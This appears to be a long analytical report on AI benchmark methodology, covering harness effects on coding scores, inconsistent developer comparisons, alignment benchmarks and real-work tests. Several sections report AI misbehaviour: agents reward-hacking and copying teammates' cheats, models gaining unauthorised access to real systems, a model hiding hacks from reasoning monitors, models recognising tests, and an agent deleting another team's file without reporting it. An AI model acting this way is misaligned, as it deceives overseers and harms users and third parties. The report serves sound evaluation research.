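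| | Claude Code | OpenClaw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 68.7 | 67.4 | 68.05 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3 | 69.0 | 67.65 |
| Average | 67.5 | 68.2 | 67.85 |

GLM-5.3 leads by 2.4 points in Claude Code and trails by 1.6 in OpenClaw. Its model effect is +0.2 and Claude Code's harness effect is −0.35, so its expected score in Claude Code is 67.85 + 0.2 − 0.35 = 67.7. Its actual score there is 68.7, so the interaction is +1.0. By symmetry, the interaction has a magnitude of 1.0 in all four cells.

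Squaring the effects turns them into variances, which add up to the total variance of the scores:

0.04 (model) + 0.12 (harness) + 1.00 (interaction) = 1.16

The interaction between model and harness accounts for 86% of the variance. A claim that one of the two models is better would be true in one harness and false in the other.

But the reversal could be chance, because Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once. The 95% intervals they report for two other differences on these tasks extend about 3.5 points either way, and both leads here are smaller than that. The size of the interaction is the sum of the two leads, 4.0 points, and its interval would extend about 5 points either way.

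The same calculation on the full table gives these variances, in squared points:

| Included | Model | Harness | Interaction | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 27.3 | 5.9 | 19.9 | 51% |
| Without Qwen | 12.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 71% |
| Without Qwen and Gemma | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 31% |
| Without Qwen, Gemma and the Nanobot harness | 2.1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 45% |

The model's share of the variance ranges from 31% to 71%, depending on which models and harnesses are included. Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small model, scores about nine points below the average of the first nine models, and leaving it out removes most of the variance between models. Among the remaining eight, which are closely matched, nearly all of the harness variance comes from Nanobot. The other six harnesses have nearly the same average score.

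The interaction also includes noise from single runs, which, judging by the published intervals, would alone produce a variance of about 1.2, nearly half of the figure for the eight matched models. Another test by Yao and colleagues suggests that the rest is hard to exploit. They used some of the tasks to choose the best harness for each model, then used the other tasks to compare those choices with a single harness chosen for all ten models. Average scores changed by no more than 0.14 points. The share of fully completed tasks rose by 2.5 to 2.7 points, so matching harnesses to models helps more when a user needs finished work.

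### Whether the harness matters more than the model

Zhang and colleagues use control theory to argue that when models of similar ability work on long tasks, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. A model chooses the next action, but only from the information that the harness supplies. The harness also determines how soon an error message reaches the model and whether important facts stay in its context. A better model makes fewer mistakes, they argue, but the harness determines how the agent responds to them.

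Harness-Bench gives reason to doubt the last step. The same tool was missing for every model in Goose, and other models found a way around this while Qwen often did not, so how an agent recovers from an error depends on the model too. Models with higher average scores also varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76), as one would expect if stronger models can compensate for a poor harness. This didn't hold for the share of fully completed tasks, where the corresponding correlation was +0.16.

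Zhang and colleagues tested their claim with three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each combination:

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness, the software an agent runs in, moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The variance in scores averaged 18.5 across harnesses for one model and 2.4 across models in one harness, a ratio of 7.8.

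That ratio depends heavily on which harnesses and models were compared. The researchers built all three harnesses themselves and made the minimal one deliberately poor. It never retries a failed tool, shortens its record or checks the work. Without that harness, the ratio falls from 7.8 to 3.3. They also chose the three models because their scores on a public coding leaderboard were within 0.8 points of one another. When models differ so little, almost any other influence will look large by comparison. Zhang and colleagues restrict their claim to comparable models and don't consider 7.8 a universal figure. They also acknowledge that a leaderboard is an imperfect test of whether models are comparable, since its scores depend on harnesses too.

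They also report that a pair of models changed order in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Six is the most possible with three models and three harnesses, but if the order in each harness were random, the average would be 4.5. Some of the reversals also depend on Kimi K2.6's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved harness, a difference of one success in 200 attempts.

Their measure gives a different result on Harness-Bench, which uses harnesses that people use in practice. For the eight closely matched models, the average variance is 4.3 between harnesses and 4.5 between models. Without Nanobot, those figures are 2.7 and 4.6. Existing harnesses can differ more than this on other tasks. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) ran one model per benchmark in five existing harnesses, and the best and worst harnesses were 23 to 34 points apart on each of four benchmarks.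 The best harness for research questions, mini-swe-agent, was next to last on command-line tasks. With only one model per benchmark, these results can't show whether the model would have mattered more than the harness.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Zhang and colleagues make. Changing the harness commonly moves a score by 5 to 10 points, which is enough to reorder leading models that are only a few points apart. It rarely puts a weak model ahead of a strong one, unless the strong model runs in a harness it can barely use.

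### One harness for all, or the best for each

A tester can run every model in the same harness or run each model in the harness that suits it best, and this choice can greatly change how models compare. On Harness-Bench, Kimi-K3 scored 8.5 points lower than GPT-5.6 Terra when both ran in Claude Code, but they were only 0.2 points apart when each ran in its best harness.

A comparison with a fixed harness shows which model does better with the same instructions, tools and memory. It suits a company that already has a harness and wants to choose a model for it. It also spares small developers from building a harness as good as their larger competitors'. However, it favours models that fit the chosen harness. Developers increasingly train a model and a harness together. Meta did so with Muse Spark 1.2 and its harness Muse Code, according to a statement Willison quotes. A model trained this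 way may do worse in other harnesses, although the model in the Surge AI study also improved in two harnesses that its training hadn't used.

Giving each model its best harness shows what the complete systems can do, which matters more to someone buying a finished coding agent. But this approach favours developers with money to spend on tuning and developers who run the test themselves, because they know their own model best. Testers also have to search for the best harness instead of assuming it is the developer's own. Ursekar and colleagues had five models improve other agents' harnesses, and only one of the five got its best average rank in its maker's harness.

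Trying several harnesses and reporting the best score can inflate the result. If seven harnesses were equally good, the highest of seven single runs on Harness-Bench would still be about 1.7 points above the true average. Choosing the harness on different tasks from those used for the reported score avoids this.

The two kinds of comparison can give very different results, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that keeps its private reasoning and summarises old moves. In the second harness, it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses the standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and believes a future general intelligence should succeed under those conditions. OpenAI recommends testing with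 the settings it uses in its own products. Both positions are reasonable, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

The comparison becomes misleading when one model gets its best harness and the others don't. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and a footnote explains that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large improvement. TNW also reports that Opus 5 cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia, so much of Astra's lead over Opus 5 may disappear when both have a good harness.

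As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues suggest running at least two models in at least two harnesses and disclosing the details of each harness. Their own test of nine model-harness combinations cost $216 in model fees. If the same model wins in both harnesses by more than chance would explain, the choice between the two remedies matters much less.

### The coding scores of September 2026

In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released models and published their scores on DeepSWE. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) objected that these scores don't come from one controlled experiment, though they look like a leaderboard. A developer may tune the harness for its new model and copy older scores for its competitors.

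The developers' own pages support part of this complaint. The table compares scores for two older models on Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page and OpenAI's launch page with the ones that Marie takes from Anthropic's announcement:

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, Claude Opus 5 | – | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| DeepSWE, GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 72.7 | 73.0 |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 50.3 |
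| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6 | 18.1 | 46.7 |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 68.3 |

On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Meta's scores are about twice as high as the others. Differences this large must come from the setup or the version of the benchmark, so a ranking that combined scores from two of these pages would be meaningless. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, a footnote from OpenAI explains part of the disagreement: Anthropic had modified some tasks and their grading, while OpenAI used the official settings and only the tasks that work offline.

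The DeepSWE scores are more consistent. According to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), every model on the benchmark's public leaderboard runs in mini-swe-agent. Meta used the same harness for its own model and took its competitors' scores from the leaderboard, so its comparison is fairer than the dispute suggests. On its page, OpenAI doesn't name a harness for this benchmark, and it gives each model's best score at any reasoning effort. On FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, OpenAI added an instruction to write clean code that follows the project's conventions, similar to one it uses in Codex. It mentions doing this only for Astra.

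Differences in reasoning effort and safety settings also make scores harder to compare. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* noted that Meta's 75.4% came from a "max" setting that developers could not yet use. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 57.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, but TechSpot reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, which OpenAI's page describes as Fable with fewer safeguards.

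Other tests rank the models differently. Fable 5.1 has the lowest of the four DeepSWE scores, but TNW reports that it leads Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents with 70 points, ahead of Astra in Codex with 67. Even with equal setups, DeepSWE could not reliably rank its top three models, which are within 1.7 points of one another. The benchmark has only 113 tasks, so a score near 75% has a standard error of about 4 points. By Miller's formula, reliably detecting a 1.7-point gap would take about 5,000 tasks.

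## Claims of improvement on alignment benchmarks

Honest behavior in one test is weak evidence that a model is aligned, because a claim about alignment concerns what the model tends to do across many situations, including untested ones. Claims about capability are easier to support, since a model that solves a difficult coding task has shown that it can solve it.

Much of the recent evidence concerns reward hacking, in which an agent cheats by satisfying a task's checks while violating its purpose. How often an agent cheats depends on its surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models, using 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour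 cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a developer tests agents one at a time, the low cheating rate it reports could be accurate but still mislead customers who run the agents in teams.

### Rare failures and recognised tests

The worst failures are also rare, so ordinary tests seldom find them. If a model does serious harm in one of every 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks will find no case 90% of the time. As a rule of thumb, a test of n tasks that finds no failures rules out only rates above 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 0.3% for 1,000 tasks. By Miller's formula, a developer would need about 470,000 tasks for each model to show that a new model had halved the one-in-10,000 rate, compared with 2,350 for the two-point gap in the earlier example.

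Developers can search records of past runs instead, but they can miss cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth, which Anthropic found later while preparing material for an outside reviewer. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts in two stages and found the same four incidents, and no others as severe.

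The figure of four in 481 million does not measure how often these models misbehave when they have the chance. All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests from one partner. The partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a similar test, with its cyber safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%.

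A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Recognising an alignment test can be enough for a model to pass it, which isn't true of a mathematics test. A newer model could therefore score better because it behaves better or because it is better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagree on whether improved training or awareness of the test explains it.

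### Safety scores that follow capability

A model's score on an alignment benchmark can also rise simply because the model is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. The title refers to presenting general gains in capability as progress in safety.

They extracted a general factor from the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. This factor accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. For every safety benchmark, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their safety scores, scoring safety so that higher always meant safer. They also correlated the safety scores with the amount of computation used in training, where they could estimate it.

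These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, graded by an AI judge | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 0.33 | 0.34 |
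| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotyped guesses | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text adventures | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |

ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench correlated more strongly with general capability than the capability benchmarks did with one another, where the average correlation was 0.68. On MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, more capable models behaved worse.

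Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to measure capability and tests of behaviour tend not to, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring whether it holds. For example, the bias benchmark BBQ has ambiguous questions whose text doesn't contain the answer, and a biased model answers them with a stereotype. A companion set adds the missing information, which turns the questions into a reading test, and scores on that set correlate at 0.77 with capability. The BBQ paper presents the companion set as a point of comparison, but Ren and colleagues found developers reporting it as a safety result.

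The choice of metric can have the same effect, as it does with calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose model A is right on 60% of questions and always gives its confidence as 60%, while model B is right on 90% and always gives 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated. One common metric, the Brier score, is the average of

(confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It comes to 0.24 for A and 0.09 for B, and lower is better, so B seems better calibrated when it is only more accurate. In the language-model data, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a metric that isolates calibration error had one of 0.20. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model.

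With only 26 models, the correlations in the middle of the table are uncertain. The approximate 95% interval is 0.31 to 0.81 for Chatbot Arena and −0.06 to 0.64 for Discrim-Eval, so the data don't clearly show that the two correlations differ. The models ranged from half a billion parameters to well over 100 billion, and such a wide range tends to raise correlations. All of them date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures for particular benchmarks may not hold for current models.

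### What such a correlation implies

A high correlation between a benchmark's scores and capability undermines the claim that a developer's safety work raised the score, because a larger model would probably have scored better anyway. The improvement may still be real, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions misleads fewer users, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues mainly want safety researchers to work on problems that general progress won't solve.

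A developer can still show a gain on a benchmark like MT-Bench that is distinct from a gain in capability. At a correlation of 0.79, capability accounts for 62% of the variation in the models' ranks, leaving 38% unexplained. Comparing the model with others of about the same capability, or with the same model before the safety training, can reveal such a gain.

A low correlation with capability doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is valid, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Scores assigned by coin toss would have no correlation with capability either. A strongly negative correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is independent of capability. The sycophancy scores were about as closely tied to capability as one capability benchmark is to another, but in the opposite direction. A developer couldn't improve the sycophancy score just by making a model larger, but a weaker model would look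 safer without any safety work.

None of these correlations measures how much harm a failure does. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that cheating could have worse consequences as models become more capable, even if the cheating rate stays the same, because they could find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect. If a new model cheats half as often but does three times as much harm each time, total harm rises by 50%.

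### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers have trained chat models extensively to refuse harmful requests, but an agent can do damage while carrying out a legitimate one. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied such cases with ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 milligrams and changed the record. A safe agent would have looked for more information or asked the user.

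An AI grader scored safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3. The 19 open-weight models scored between 1.2 and 1.8 on safety, typically because they acted at the first opportunity. Plaut concludes that developers' safety training may not carry over to complex agent tasks. The scores show that the training was not enough, but some of it may have carried over. To find out, researchers would have to test the same models without that training.

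Plaut also examined whether safety gains survive later training for helpfulness. Earlier studies of chat models had often found that they don't, and that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Plaut took four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and trained them on pairs of transcripts from ToolEmu, making the higher-scoring transcript in each pair more likely. Some versions trained only for safety, some only for helpfulness, and some for one and then the other. The share of the safety gain that persisted is

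(safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

where "both" means safety training followed by helpfulness training. If the three scores were 2.34, 1.50 and 2.50, the share would be 0.84/1.00, or 84%. That was also the average in the experiment, with a range from 64% to 105% across models and settings. In the reverse order, almost none of the helpfulness gain survived the safety training.

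Plaut guarded against some easy errors by testing the models on tasks they hadn't trained on, repeating the experiment with three random splits of the tasks, and using a different AI grader for testing than for training. But the later helpfulness training raised helpfulness only a little, and Plaut has not ruled out that the safety gain lasted only because this training had little effect. The result would be more convincing if the models had become much more helpful and stayed safe.

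Across all the training runs, changes in safety and helpfulness were negatively correlated, and a straight line explained 77% of the variation. Even training for both at once only moved a model along that line. But released models show that the trade-off can be avoided. By one grader's scores, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 were equally helpful at 2.60, but GPT-5.1 scored 2.51 on safety and GPT-4.1 scored 1.77. A developer can hide such a trade-off by reporting only safety scores, since an agent that refuses every task typically gets the top mark for safety and zero for helpfulness.

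There is more evidence that bad behaviour carries over from one situation to another than that good behaviour does. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem with an empty record of teammates' work. Of these, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. The agents picked up this behaviour from what they had read, without any training. Anthropic found in August 2026 that training can have a similar effect. Models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). This gives some support to the view in the headline of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) that minor cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings.

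Reducing one kind of misbehaviour should reduce others if they have a common source, but instructions against cheating can also change how models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under stricter instructions. The remaining cheating shifted from one method towards another, so a benchmark that looked only for the original method would have exaggerated the improvement.

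### Measured misbehaviour and actual misbehaviour

Researchers can count only the cheating they detect. If false alarms are rare,

measured rate ≈ true rate × share of cheating detected

If a monitor catches 80% of one model's cheating but only 40% of its successor's, the measured rate of cheating will halve even if both models cheat equally often.

Google saw a measure improve in this misleading way during a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Over the run, the model's use of terms related to hacking fell by 61%, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from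 Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

Suppose the run began with 100 hacks, of which 11 were silent. If the 26% rise applies to the hacks themselves, the run ended with 126, of which 46 were silent and 80 were mentioned. Someone monitoring the model's vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while silent hacks quadrupled. This calculation is rough because features associated with hacking are not confirmed hacks. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the model's reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

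Asking the model afterwards is also unreliable. AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. When AISI asked them about it, they called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI counted the cheating by having a language model review every action, and checked this monitor against cases that people had identified. Because the monitor can still miss cheating, AISI treats the measured rates as lower bounds.

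*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds deliberate loopholes to Terminal-Bench tasks so that a program, rather than a human or AI judge, can tell whether an agent used one. This makes detection far more reliable for those loopholes, but a model could avoid them and still cheat in other ways.

Undetected cheating also distorts capability scores. In Kouremetis's study, models passed 41.5% of the tasks under the ordinary prompt, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so the models solved only 26.1% of the tasks legitimately. A model that cheats less than its predecessor may therefore score lower on a capability benchmark even if it is just as capable.

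### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares models on the same scenarios. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report doing so.

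| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data, and publishes every result, which limits selective reporting. Developers' own alignment scores rarely allow such a direct comparison.

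Models with very different tendencies can have the same average over scenarios. In a test with 25 scenarios, a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario has the same average as one that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others. The second model would be useless to someone whose work resembles that one scenario.

This also affects how much of the ranking would hold in new scenarios. In the worst case, where a model either always or never cheats in a given scenario, the standard error is about 4 points for a rate near 4% and about 10 points for a rate near 63%. The choice of scenarios could then explain the 3.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but not the 62-point gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

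General capability is a poor explanation for that larger gap. On DeepSWE, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored almost as high as GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model with the lowest cheating rate. One pair of models is weak evidence, though, and capability could still reduce cheating, because an agent that can do a task properly has less reason to cheat. Repeating Ren and colleagues' calculation on all 20 models would help to settle this, but it would not show whether some models recognised the scenarios as tests more often than others.

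### METR's review of a low-risk claim

Developers also make broader claims that no single benchmark can support. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. It bases this on claims about what the models can do undetected, how they tend to behave, and whether safeguards would stop them. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

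Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

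If risk is low because a model can't do much harm, a more capable successor may be more dangerous even with the same alignment scores. Evidence that the model reliably behaves well would be more useful for predicting how its successors will behave, but METR found this the weakest part of the argument.

An outside reviewer can also consider evidence that the public can't see. METR came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested because of examples that the company had withheld from the public version. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and promised to update its findings if changes to the public version materially affected its opinions.

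Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the models themselves. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or block its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. But when a developer can block a review, readers may never learn of an unfavourable one, which is the same problem that arises when a developer publishes only its best scores.

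## Benchmark gains compared with performance on real work

An employer who hires by exam can check a year later whether the people with the highest marks do better work. Psychologists use the term "predictive validity" for how well a test predicts such a result, which they call the criterion. For a language model, the criterion might be the number of its bug fixes that a software project accepts, or the hours it saves a team.

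Gains on a benchmark have to be checked against a measure of real work from outside the benchmark. If a developer compared SWE-bench Verified with a second set of GitHub issues, and again graded the answers by running each project's tests, a model that writes messy code that passes tests would do well on both. The scores would agree even if no maintainer would accept the code. The same limit applies when Zhu predicts scores on economic benchmarks from scores on other benchmarks.

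How much a score helps a buyer depends on how far apart the models are. Suppose that benchmark scores and results in use both follow a bell curve across models, with a correlation of r. If one model scores d standard deviations higher than another, the chance that it also does better in use is

Φ(r × d / √(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a correlation of 0.8, a model that leads by two standard deviations is also better in use 97% of the time. With a lead of half a standard deviation this falls to 68%, and with a tenth to 54%, which is hardly better than a coin toss. Nobody has measured results in use for enough models to estimate r well.

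### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

In a real project, a maintainer reads each patch (a proposed change to the code) and decides whether to merge it, even if it passes the tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

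The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Some rejections therefore come from differences in judgement between maintainers. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

The adjusted acceptance rates averaged 24 points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem.

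METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure comes from only 47 human patches, so the true value could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. By a rough calculation, that would put the gap between 17 and 30 points, so the gap is real even at the low end.

In the study, Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 issues and its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 51, but the number of patches that maintainers would merge hardly rose. Many of the new patches that passed the tests failed review on code quality. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on nearly the same number of issues, 61 and 63, but GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality.

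It is less clear whether the gap between benchmark scores and acceptance is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when they were released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the scores.

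METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient than a real one. It was also stricter in one way, because the models got only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems.

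Tests can also reject correct solutions because, as OpenAI notes, developers write them to check one specific change. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, and they found a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. With a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as about 18%, but overly lenient grading was clearly the larger problem in these three projects.

Employers pay for finished work per hour, which patch acceptance still doesn't fully measure. In METR's trial from early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR points out that the best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without help.

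That result is now out of date. In February 2026, METR published early results from a second trial that used newer tools. Developers who had been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though neither difference was statistically significant. METR considered the data weak evidence because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks for which they wanted to use it. The trial therefore probably missed some of the tasks on which AI helps most.

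### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposed testing models on tasks people regularly do in their jobs and repeating the test as models improve. Its author tried this in February 2026 with his own work as a researcher, and the models failed every task.

In October, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's staff graded the results by hand, using the standards they apply to one another's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

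Six weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two have roughly the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task.

If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's best model gained about five points on the index between them but none on Epoch's work tasks. Anthropic's gained eight points on the index and 17 on the tasks. A reader who knew only the index scores would have expected both to improve on the tasks.

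In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that a score of 65% means the work met 65% of the items on the grading list, and that a person who handed in such work would have to revise it. The score does not mean that the model saves 65% of the time, because the items its work meets may be the easy ones. For the same reason, Fable 5.2's lead over Astra does not show that it completes more tasks without help, though it may still save an employee some corrections.

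Many of the failures involved judgement. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. In November, Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to improve a draft by reviewing it.

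The models did better when the task was well defined, as in coding and data analysis. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch had already dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. This pattern may explain part of the gap between benchmarks and work, because benchmark developers favour tasks that a program can grade, and those are usually well defined.

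Epoch is one employer, with an unusual mix of work, and its staff set both the tasks and the standard. There were also only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, the average difference would have a standard error of about 9 points. A 17-point lead would be just under two standard errors, so it could plausibly be much smaller on a different set of tasks from the same office.

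Another test ranks the two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law, but reports that it is weak at software engineering. Both results can be right, because a model's performance varies with the kind of work. A law firm would have more reason to trust GDPx, while a small research group would have more reason to trust Epoch's test.

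### GDPval and whole freelance projects

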